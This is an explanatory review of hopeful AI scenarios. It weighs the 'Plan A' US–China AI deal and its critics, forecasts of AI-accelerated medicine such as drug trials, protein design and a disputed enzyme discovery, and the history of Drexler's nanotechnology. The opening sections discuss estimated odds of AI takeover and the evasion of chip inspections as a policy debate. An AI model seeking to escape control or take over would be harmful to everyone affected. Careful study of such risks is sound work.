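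How much Plan A helps depends on how hard alignment is, and the authors disagree about that. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A between 70% and 81%, but their estimates for Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). Plan A raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Someone slightly more optimistic than Greenblatt might reasonably decide that the deal isn't worth the trouble.

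The team rejects Plan B mainly because sabotage could lead to war, and because politicians might carry out the sabotage but neglect the safety work. They are much more sympathetic to Plan S, and think it might even be better than Plan A. But they worry that a complete halt would probably collapse within a decade or so, and that researchers would have learned less about alignment by then because they had no stronger systems to study. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, prefers Plan S. Mowshowitz quotes him calling *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Soares expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, and hopes that attempting Plan A would frighten governments into Plan S.

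### Is superintelligence close enough to matter?

Many critics reject the premise and go no further. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to begin, and describes a "chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that AI research has steeply diminishing returns, which makes a sudden leap improbable. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute suspects that 50% growth in a single year could only be "science fantasy".

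Mowshowitz thinks Lee and Naam are wrong about superintelligence but accepts that anyone who agrees with them should oppose Plan A, because it would then have drawbacks and no benefits. Its authors defend themselves partly with their forecasting record. When they graded *AI 2027* against events, progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast speed, and at about 75% once they included data up to July 2026. The forecast was too fast, but an error of that size puts it off by a year or two, not decades. Sceptics need a reason why progress will stop, and Kokotajlo points out that researchers have got past each supposed barrier within a couple of years.

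The economic criticism is stronger. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, notes that AI's measured abilities have risen much faster than its effects on the world. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who installs AI systems for companies attributes this gap to liability, procurement and office habits, which a more capable model would not remove. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. That shows companies are buying AI, but not that they could reorganise a whole economy in three years. Plan A's case for a slowdown doesn't depend on 50% growth, though the dividend does.

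### Would the United States and China agree?

The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the inspection plan covers in detail how each country could destroy the other's chips, but hardly covers how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and shout at each other before eventually agreeing on a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

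Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because radar can show that missiles are in the air. There is no such signal for a dangerous advance in AI, so governments would have to rely on experts, who disagree. And a country that came to depend less on chips than its rival might destroy everybody's to gain an advantage. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than an unregulated race, and offered to adopt a better decision procedure if somebody proposed one. But a government would want to see that procedure before it put its most valuable machines within a rival's reach.

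China might also not feel that it needs a deal. The same critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries and robots. The author replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries would have to want one at the same time. Another commentator, Yishan, expects China to accept equality but never a treaty that makes American superiority permanent. The scenario gives 35% of computing power and robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else, which is the kind of treaty Yishan expects China to reject.

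Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies who planned campaigns together while still spying on each other. But they had a common enemy who was already attacking, whereas Plan A would need its two governments to be equally afraid of something that hadn't happened yet.

The team paid Ngo to criticise its drafts, and he thinks it worries too much about China. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both the United States and China that their leaders will become cautious of their own accord, and he thinks an international agreement would last longer if it grew out of domestic law. The team moved towards this view in August 2026, when it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. The team thinks this would slow China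 too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

### Who would control the controllers?

Naam accepts that the authors mean well but calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, says states have done far more harm than companies, and that it makes little sense to fear concentrated power and then build a powerful inspection system.

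The details give them some support. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the limits on private use of AI, meaning use that leaves no stored record. Privacy is guaranteed for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a weaker, probabilistic guarantee covers 100 million, and 100 billion have neither guarantee. So only about a thousandth of the world's AI would have any guarantee of privacy, at a time when people use AI to run their businesses and election campaigns. The plan also bans more advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run at home.

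*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government can already inspect data centres and take over companies if it wants to. Plan A would let the public and other countries see what the government sees, and would leave many more companies at the frontier. One author has also said that the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open weights. If so, it would be better to drop the ban and expand the private share. In the comments on the response, a member of the Plan A team concedes that more government involvement may be "a genuine downside".

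### Selective optimism

Ngo mainly objects to the form of *AI 2040*. He calls it an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation, so readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included because they seemed realistic. Alexander says the scenario's rule is that America makes only good decisions and everybody else behaves naturally. But that rule doesn't make clear whether the authors think handing authority to AI in 2040 would be good or merely the best they can hope for. In the scenario, people are only beginning to trust AI in 2039. Ngo thinks a year is far too short for ordinary citizens to understand such a decision, let alone consent to it, and he advised the team to remove all dates after the deal.

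In its reply to Krier, the team admits it wishes it had separated hopes from forecasts more clearly. Larsen points readers to a supplement that sorts the assumptions. The team also argues that policy papers without a story are worse, because they let people avoid saying what would happen. That is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't justify putting 2040 in the title, which has made an arbitrary date the best-known thing about the plan.

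### Could anyone hold progress back for ten years?

Under Plan A, developers would bring AI up to the level of the best human experts and then keep it there for five years while the world's computing power kept growing. The plan's threshold for declaring chips, 0.001% of the world total, is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of around 280 million in 2029. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as many. Some readers doubt that the world could stay so close to superintelligence for so long without someone building it. One of them, in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, asks what would happen if a secret project found a design closer to the human brain that needed far fewer chips.

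The answer there is that sudden breakthroughs that work with much less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. They have, but Plan A would have billions of expert-level AI systems doing research, and if even a few of them or their users were looking for such a shortcut, the past might be a poor guide. Open research would help inspectors notice a dangerous idea early, but it would also show the idea to everyone who was hiding chips. This seems to be the plan's most serious technical weakness. Larsen's team admits to "tons of uncertainty" in *Additional research for Plan A*, a post published the day after the launch.

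### What each route takes for granted

| Route | Politics | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Governments restrict profitable products that people already use, and rivals abroad do the same | Limited systems can provide most of the benefits of AGI |
| d/acc | Many separate groups pay for defences before an attack, with little central direction | Defence can keep up with attack, and no single AI gets far ahead |
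| Plan A | The United States and China accept inspections and keep their agreement for a decade | Superintelligence is near, it needs chips that inspectors can find, and expert-level AI can help to make it safe |

The easier a route is politically, the more it depends on favourable technical assumptions. Plan A makes the heaviest political demands, and puts its own odds at only 3–15% as a result. It demands so much because its technical assumptions are more pessimistic than those of the other two. If narrow tools could cure most diseases, or cheap defences could stop most attacks, there would be no need for measures such as putting Chinese data centres in Canada.

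Some first steps make sense on more than one route. Keeping track of chips would help enforce both Aguirre's cap and the deal with China. Secure hardware is on Buterin's list, and inspectors would need it too. The routes differ on expensive steps, such as withdrawing agents from sale or pausing training, because the case for those depends heavily on how close superintelligence is.

Buterin suggests that people who expect AI to be a normal technology and people who fear superintelligence could agree now on what would change their minds. They would list triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and promise to seriously consider a slowdown if enough of them occurred within a set time. Both groups could sign, because the first thinks the triggers will never be met and the second thinks they will. Mowshowitz would welcome such a bargain but doubts that anyone could hold people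 to it, since AI has already passed several supposed red lines and hardly anyone stopped to think.

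## What could AI do for biology and medicine, and how fast?

Most hopeful scenarios promise better health, whichever route they take to get there. Amodei gives the most detailed list, for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives:

- *Infections:* vaccines or treatments for nearly all natural ones, though fast-evolving hospital bacteria may hold out.
- *Cancer:* at least 95% fewer cases and deaths.
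- *Genetic disease:* embryo screening prevents most of it, and a safer successor to the gene-editing tool CRISPR cures most of it in people already born.
- *Alzheimer's disease:* prevention, though existing damage may be very hard to reverse.
- *Ageing:* a lifespan of about 150 years.
- *"Biological freedom":* control over one's own weight, appearance and reproduction.

He used no rigorous method to draw up the list and expects to get details wrong. Some items extend a past trend. For example, cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so he thinks researchers would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, death rates would fall by 87% in a hundred years, which is consistent with "most", but a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

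### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei pictures AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new ways to measure things. Biologists who doubt that AI will transform their field often picture a tool for analysing data instead, which is no help when the data are poor.

Even millions of virtual biologists would face limits. Cells grow at their own pace, and an animal experiment can take months. Good data are scarce because it is hard to isolate one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a cell. Metabolism is so complicated that changing one part has unpredictable results. Laws and ethics restrict what researchers may do to people. Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around some of these limits, for example by developing lab tests to replace animal experiments.

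He thinks biology could still speed up tenfold because more than half of its progress, by his estimate, comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Examples include CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on hundreds at once.

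If discovery went ten times faster, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because too many experiments would have to work on the first try.

CRISPR is a less helpful example than it looks, because part of the delay came from a shortage of data, which Amodei himself lists as a limit on what intelligence can do. In 2005, biologists searched collections of genomes and worked out that the DNA between CRISPR's repeats came from viruses. Those collections barely existed in the 1980s, so a genius in 1990 would have had little to search. Successful researchers also attract money and staff, which helps them succeed again. Talent clearly matters, but the tenfold figure is a guess.

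### A "century in a decade"

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar figure by calculating how much research AI could do. Their model covers technology as a whole and includes two reasons why adding researchers brings diminishing returns.

Researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so making technology advance ten times faster takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Discoveries also get harder as the easier ones are made, so keeping up the faster pace requires effort to grow by 40% a year, whereas the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by 29. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort must therefore rise to roughly 620 times its level before the speed-up (21.5 × 29).

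They then estimate that AI research effort will grow about fivefold a year once AI systems can collectively match human researchers, even if developers can no longer scale up training. Over ten years, that is an increase of about ten million times. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000 times. They still conclude that a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

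The margin is enormous only if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times faster than usual. That version leaves out the growing difficulty of making discoveries, and they admit that with this included, "the case no longer seems clear".

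Their result is also an average over all fields. They say that mathematics, computer science and simulation could provide the century's worth of progress even if medicine didn't advance at all, and they name drug development as one of the slower fields. So their calculation could be right even if Amodei's medical predictions are wrong.

### Why trials decide the speed

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in people. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave eight years of testing.

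The delay matters most when researchers need to see how one drug works in people before they can design a better one. The table shows how many rounds of testing and redesign would fit into ten years.

| | Discovery | Testing | Total | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 0.8 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.2 |
| Testing cut to one year as well | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 7.1 |

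At today's speed, a century fits about eight rounds of discovery and trials. If only discovery gets faster, a decade fits just one. If trials also shrink to one year, a decade fits seven, close to Amodei's compressed century. His forecast for medicine therefore depends heavily on whether trials can become that short.

### Could testing speed up too?

Amodei thinks clinical trials can go faster. He blames much of the delay on bureaucracy, but more of it on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and measuring such a small benefit reliably takes a huge trial. As a rule, a trial of a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks about a year per drug is realistic.

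COVID-19 was an unusually easy case, though, because the virus spread so fast that a few months were enough to show who was protected. Healthy volunteers in a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's might take many years to develop the disease, however good the drug was. A strong effect also doesn't help researchers find rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial needs about 15,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

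Better drug candidates would also fail less often in trials. Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with the alternatives in up to 3,000 patients. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so about one in sixteen passes all three. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate, twice as many drugs would succeed, but each would still take as long to test. The higher pass rate would, however, save years for patients who would otherwise have waited through repeated failures.

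Running ten times as many trials in parallel could produce ten times as many drugs, if there were enough patients, but the first drug would arrive no sooner.

Prediction could shorten the trials themselves. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes companies that simulate trials in the hope of making human studies more successful. The article opens with a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, which the company expected to bring in up to $5 billion a year in sales. The drug missed its goal in a late-stage trial, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value. A good simulation might have predicted the failure before Novartis ran the trial.

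A reader commenting at Asimov Press, which publishes writing about biology, argues that the slowness of today's trials isn't very relevant to a world with a century of new science. The point is reasonable for simulations, which could become far better. But before letting simulations replace trials, regulators would want to see them predict the results of many real trials, which would still run at today's speed.

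Governments could shorten some delays now, without AI, by changing their rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Stronger drugs, better prediction and quicker regulators could plausibly halve the eight years between them. A decade would then fit about two rounds, which would help patients greatly but fall well short of a century's progress.

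### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. It is doubtful whether even this drug counts as AI-discovered, because the company Nimbus found it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI has to do.

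Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Pacheco (2026) reports in *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* that it has begun a phase 3 trial. Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau cites VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early-stage trial.

AI drugs do better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau warns that this advantage may not last. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, comment that "rhetoric is no substitute for results". Caution is reasonable because phase 1 mostly tests safety, and AI can improve a molecule's chemistry without anyone understanding the disease any better. Phase 2 tests whether the molecule acts on the right target in the body, which is harder to get right.

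They are right about the results so far, but those results are weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. Drugs now in late trials came from far weaker AI than today's, and his forecast starts only once AI can do nearly everything a biologist does. A drug designed by a 2026 model would not normally reach patients until the 2030s.

### Proteins and laboratory work

The evidence of faster research is much better. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude models can design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as well as leading human experts or better. Many modern medicines work by binding to a protein. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of a Claude model's designs worked against one target, RBX1, compared with 3.7% of people's designs in an earlier competition. The competition may have attracted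 many weak entries, so the gap probably overstates Claude's lead over the best human designers.

Claude also produced 12 binders that attach to the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, so researchers could test the same molecule in animals and in people. These results don't show that the binders would make good medicines, which also have to reach the right tissue and avoid harming the patient.

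Other laboratories are using AI to design proteins that do more than bind. A team led by Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, designed a new enzyme that cuts DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. It belongs to a family of very small enzymes that are probably the ancestors of those used in CRISPR. The same abilities also make it easier to engineer a pandemic, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count bioweapons among the main dangers of rapid progress.

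Parts of Amodei's virtual biologist already exist. Anthropic released Claude Science in the summer of 2026. According to R&D World, it links Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and other resources, divides work among specialist agents, and has a separate agent check citations and calculations.

These agents can still fail at simple tasks. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking several of them to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were too inaccurate to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave them a conventional program for retrieving the data. Such tools make existing data easier to use, but they don't help with experiments that nobody has done.

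### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a nearly direct test of Amodei's claim about discoveries. Anthropic, his company, set up a biology group in spring 2026 to see whether AI could speed up discoveries like CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

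One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines repeated sequences like those in CRISPR with an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Its function is still unknown. Anthropic says that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that people did all the laboratory work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who has worked at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also shared its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery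 is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre calls the result "essentially the same finding" but doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

If Mestre is right about the overlap, the Copenhagen team found the system first but had not published the finding. That would weaken Anthropic's claim to a new discovery, but not necessarily Amodei's argument. If Claude found the system independently, it did in a day what specialists had considered worth years of study, but the speed is much less impressive if people steered the search towards it.

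The history of CRISPR suggests a further reason for caution. Biologists noticed its repeats in the 1980s and spent the following decades finding out what they were for. Claude's agents have made it faster to notice such things, but Amodei's forecast also depends on AI making it faster to understand them. The new enzyme will be a good test of whether AI can do that.

### Living longer

The nearest thing to a result on ageing is a phase 2a study of rentosertib, published in September 2026, which found that the drug may lower patients' predicted biological age (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*). The researchers used six "ageing clocks", statistical models that estimate age from the proteins in a person's body. But these patients had a serious lung disease, and treating it might make their proteins look younger without slowing ageing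 itself.

Amodei thinks this field may most need a measure of ageing that stays reliable even when researchers design drugs to improve people's scores on it. With such a measure, they could test a drug in months instead of decades. But to find out whether a measure is that reliable, researchers have to follow treated people for years and see whether they live longer.

His prediction of a 150-year lifespan rests mainly on the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled, from about 40 to 75. He adds that some drugs lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%. But much of the human gain came from preventing early deaths, mostly of children, and he acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different task.

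An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add about eight years of life. Adding 75 years this way would take more than nine halvings, a more than 600-fold cut in risk. Curing diseases one at a time is therefore very unlikely to bring lifespans anywhere near 150, and medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing to get there.

A large trial would detect early progress, such as a halved death rate among 80-year-olds, within a year or two. Confirming a lifespan of 150 would take far longer, because someone who started treatment at 75 in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2110. Amodei accepts that researchers might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year timeframe without yet knowing it.

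A one-year fellowship from the Foresight Institute could help an early-career scientist start a project on ageing, but a pharmaceutical company or a government would have to pay for large trials of a drug against ageing.

### What has arrived by late 2026

| Promise | Most advanced result from AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Protein design and searches of DNA databases | Arrived for some tasks |
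| An end to most infections | A vaccine tested successfully in people | Early human evidence |
| An end to most cancer | Several drugs under study | No cure yet |
| Better treatment of other diseases | Zasocitinib awaiting a decision, rentosertib in phase 3 | Late-stage testing |
| Cures for genetic disease | A new enzyme that cuts DNA | Laboratory only |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's | Research on predicting who will develop it | No evidence of prevention |
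| A lifespan of 150 | Lower scores on ageing clocks | No evidence of longer life |
| Biological freedom | None comparable | No evidence yet |

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, that will be weak evidence for a compressed century, because the drug's discovery relied on older methods and its trials ran at the usual speed. A better test is whether drugs designed by today's models pass phase 2 more than a third of the time, but few of those results are likely before about 2029.

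## What became of the nanotechnology vision?

It is too early to check most of Amodei's medical forecasts, but the hopeful scenario for nanotechnology is forty years old, so we can compare it with what happened. Eric Drexler set it out in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, the year he co-founded the Foresight Institute. He worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT.

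### Chemistry by position

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide. They can choose the ingredients and the temperature, but not where one molecule meets another. *Engines of Creation* gives the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist can rarely replace one particular atom by mixing. Drexler proposed holding the large molecule still and pressing a small reactive one against the chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. This is called mechanosynthesis. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would use it to make whole products.

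Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids in the order they specify. Drexler expected engineers to start by designing new proteins that could act as tools. Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot, so these protein tools would build tougher machines from metal, ceramic or diamond. Some of these machines would be "assemblers", programmable arms that could put together almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.

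A single arm would be too slow to be useful. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to place them all. Doing it in three hours would take about five million billion arms. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts the book's arm design at four million atoms, so together they would weigh less than half a gram. The hard part is making so many arms, and Drexler's solution was to have machines build more machines.

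*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's arithmetic. A replicator made of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms a second, copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours, to more than 68 billion replicators weighing about a milligram in total. Eight hours later they would weigh a tonne, and before the end of the second day they would outweigh the Earth, though in practice they would run out of raw material long before that.

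*Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory instead of a free-floating replicator. The smallest machines join molecules into tiny blocks, larger machines join those into bigger blocks, and so on. If each stage joined a thousand pieces, ten stages would be enough to build a car from atoms. Freitas and Merkle summarise the design as a factory weighing about a kilogram that would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. It could also copy itself in an hour, so one factory could become about a thousand in ten hours if supplied with chemicals and electricity.

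Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the field in about 2015, lists the book's main estimates. The last column adds some comparisons.

| | Estimate in *Nanosystems* | In other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Within about 0.1 nanometres | The width of a hydrogen atom |
| Speed of each device | Over 10⁶ operations a second | |
| Output | 1 kg in under 10⁴ seconds | Less than three hours |
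| Growth | Equipment doubles in under 10⁴ seconds | More than eight doublings a day |
| Logic gate | About 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres | A cube two nanometres across |
| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt | An H100 chip does roughly 10¹² simple calculations |
| Strength of parts | Over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | About 25 times a high-strength steel |

These figures are all calculations from known physics about machines that don't exist. Rintamaki, who set out to check them chapter by chapter, thinks the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would turn out slower and weaker.

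### Cheap goods and new weapons

The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* says the raw materials would be bulk chemicals that typically cost tens of cents a kilogram. Cheap materials alone wouldn't make the products cheap. Silicon is cheap too, but computer chips are expensive because the factories that make them cost billions. The promise of low prices therefore depends on factories that copy themselves.

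Another chapter in the same series, the Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, tells the story of Desert Rose, a small desert firm. Its plant has twelve vats, ranging from the size of a kitchen sink to the size of a small swimming pool. Maria, one of the owners, has adapted a molecular processor to turn heavy-metal pollution back into stable minerals, which she ships to refill an old open-pit mine. The story would have suited the 2022 worldbuilding contest, and it shares a weakness with many entries in that the technology already works when the story begins.

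Supporters hoped for surgical instruments small enough to operate on single cells, and even on the molecules inside them, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*. *Engines of Creation* went further and envisioned near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system.

Drexler wrote about the dangers in the same book, in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". The public's attention went to "grey goo", in which tiny replicators consume the living world to make more of themselves. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating technology in *Wired*, and two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about it. Drexler later argued that nobody would need free-floating replicators, because fixed factories would be more practical. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004)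 compares an arm taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, since neither would work.

That is a good answer to accidents, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse. Open Philanthropy's investigators were more worried about weapons. A country with APM could quickly make large numbers of drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium, with hardly any industry. Desert Rose is attractive because a whole factory fits in one room, but that would also make weapons factories very hard to find.

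### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known scientific dispute about APM took place in four letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces them. Richard Smalley was a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work on nanotechnology.

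Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place. Smalley answered that controlling a molecule would take even more fingers than controlling a single atom, because there are more atoms to control. Drexler's argument was stronger, because the bonds inside a molecule already provide most of the control that Smalley wanted from fingers.

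They then argued about water. Drexler had pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. A dry assembler, he wrote, would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes, because conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together. He added that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from vapour. In June 2004 he wrote to the magazine that no scientist he knew of had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). Smalley's claim was too strong, because chip factories already do chemistry without water.

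Smalley's best argument was about control. Many atoms move at once in a reaction, and a mechanical arm can push in only a few directions. He wrote that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and that pushing two molecules together will usually produce the wrong reaction. Drexler replied that engineers would choose reactions that work, and would change the position, the molecules or the target if one combination gave the wrong product. Holding molecules apart until the right moment would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "a very, very short list". Neither man could settle this by letter, because the answer depends on how many reactions work reliably and whether they are enough to build a machine.

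In the last letter, Smalley turned to public fear. He had read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought that false reassurance was the greater danger, and that a country which failed to develop the technology would in effect disarm. The children's fears were not evidence about the chemistry, but they mattered to Smalley, a leading advocate of government research, because he thought such fears could erode public support for nanotechnology.

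### How the word changed its meaning

Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s as a name for what assemblers would do. By 2003 so many people used the word for other things that he had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the field largely by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Under that definition, stain-resistant coatings and carbon nanotubes are both nanotechnology.

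The broad definition suited both scientists and politicians. The New Atlantis (2004) observed that lawmakers who voted for the money were picturing Drexler's molecular factories, while the industry was aiming for products such as stain-free "nano-pants". By 2015 the initiative's annual budget was over $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards APM in it. By comparison, the Foresight Institute's total revenue in 2013 was $814,135.

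Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility was holding the field back. Richard Jones, a physicist then at Sheffield, thought the science was hard, and that much of what nanoscientists already did was directly relevant to Drexler's proposals. Both explanations are probably partly right. But if Jones is right, the billions in funding that Drexler's proposals didn't receive matter less than his supporters believe.

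The 2002 report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, offered a different hopeful story for nanotechnology. It joined nanotechnology to biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, on the grounds that all four deal with systems whose smallest working parts are at the nanoscale, so tools from one field would help the others. A brain implant, for example, needs electrodes fine enough for neurons, materials that living tissue will tolerate, software to decode the signals, and a theory of what the signals mean. One hope in the report was for fast direct links between brains and machines within about twenty years. Because none of this required assemblers, officials could endorse a grand vision of nanotechnology without taking a side in Drexler's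 dispute.

### The reports of 2006 and 2007

In 2003 Congress asked the National Academies whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules jostle in a liquid until they fit together. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concludes that it could for materials and fairly simple devices. Complex products are a problem because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each part had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, about 95% of objects with 55 parts would come out perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 objects with 10,000 parts would.

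The committee also considered Drexler's wider proposal. According to Open Philanthropy, it identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations. However, it declined to rely on them because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space rockets and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether such factories could be built. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to physical results.

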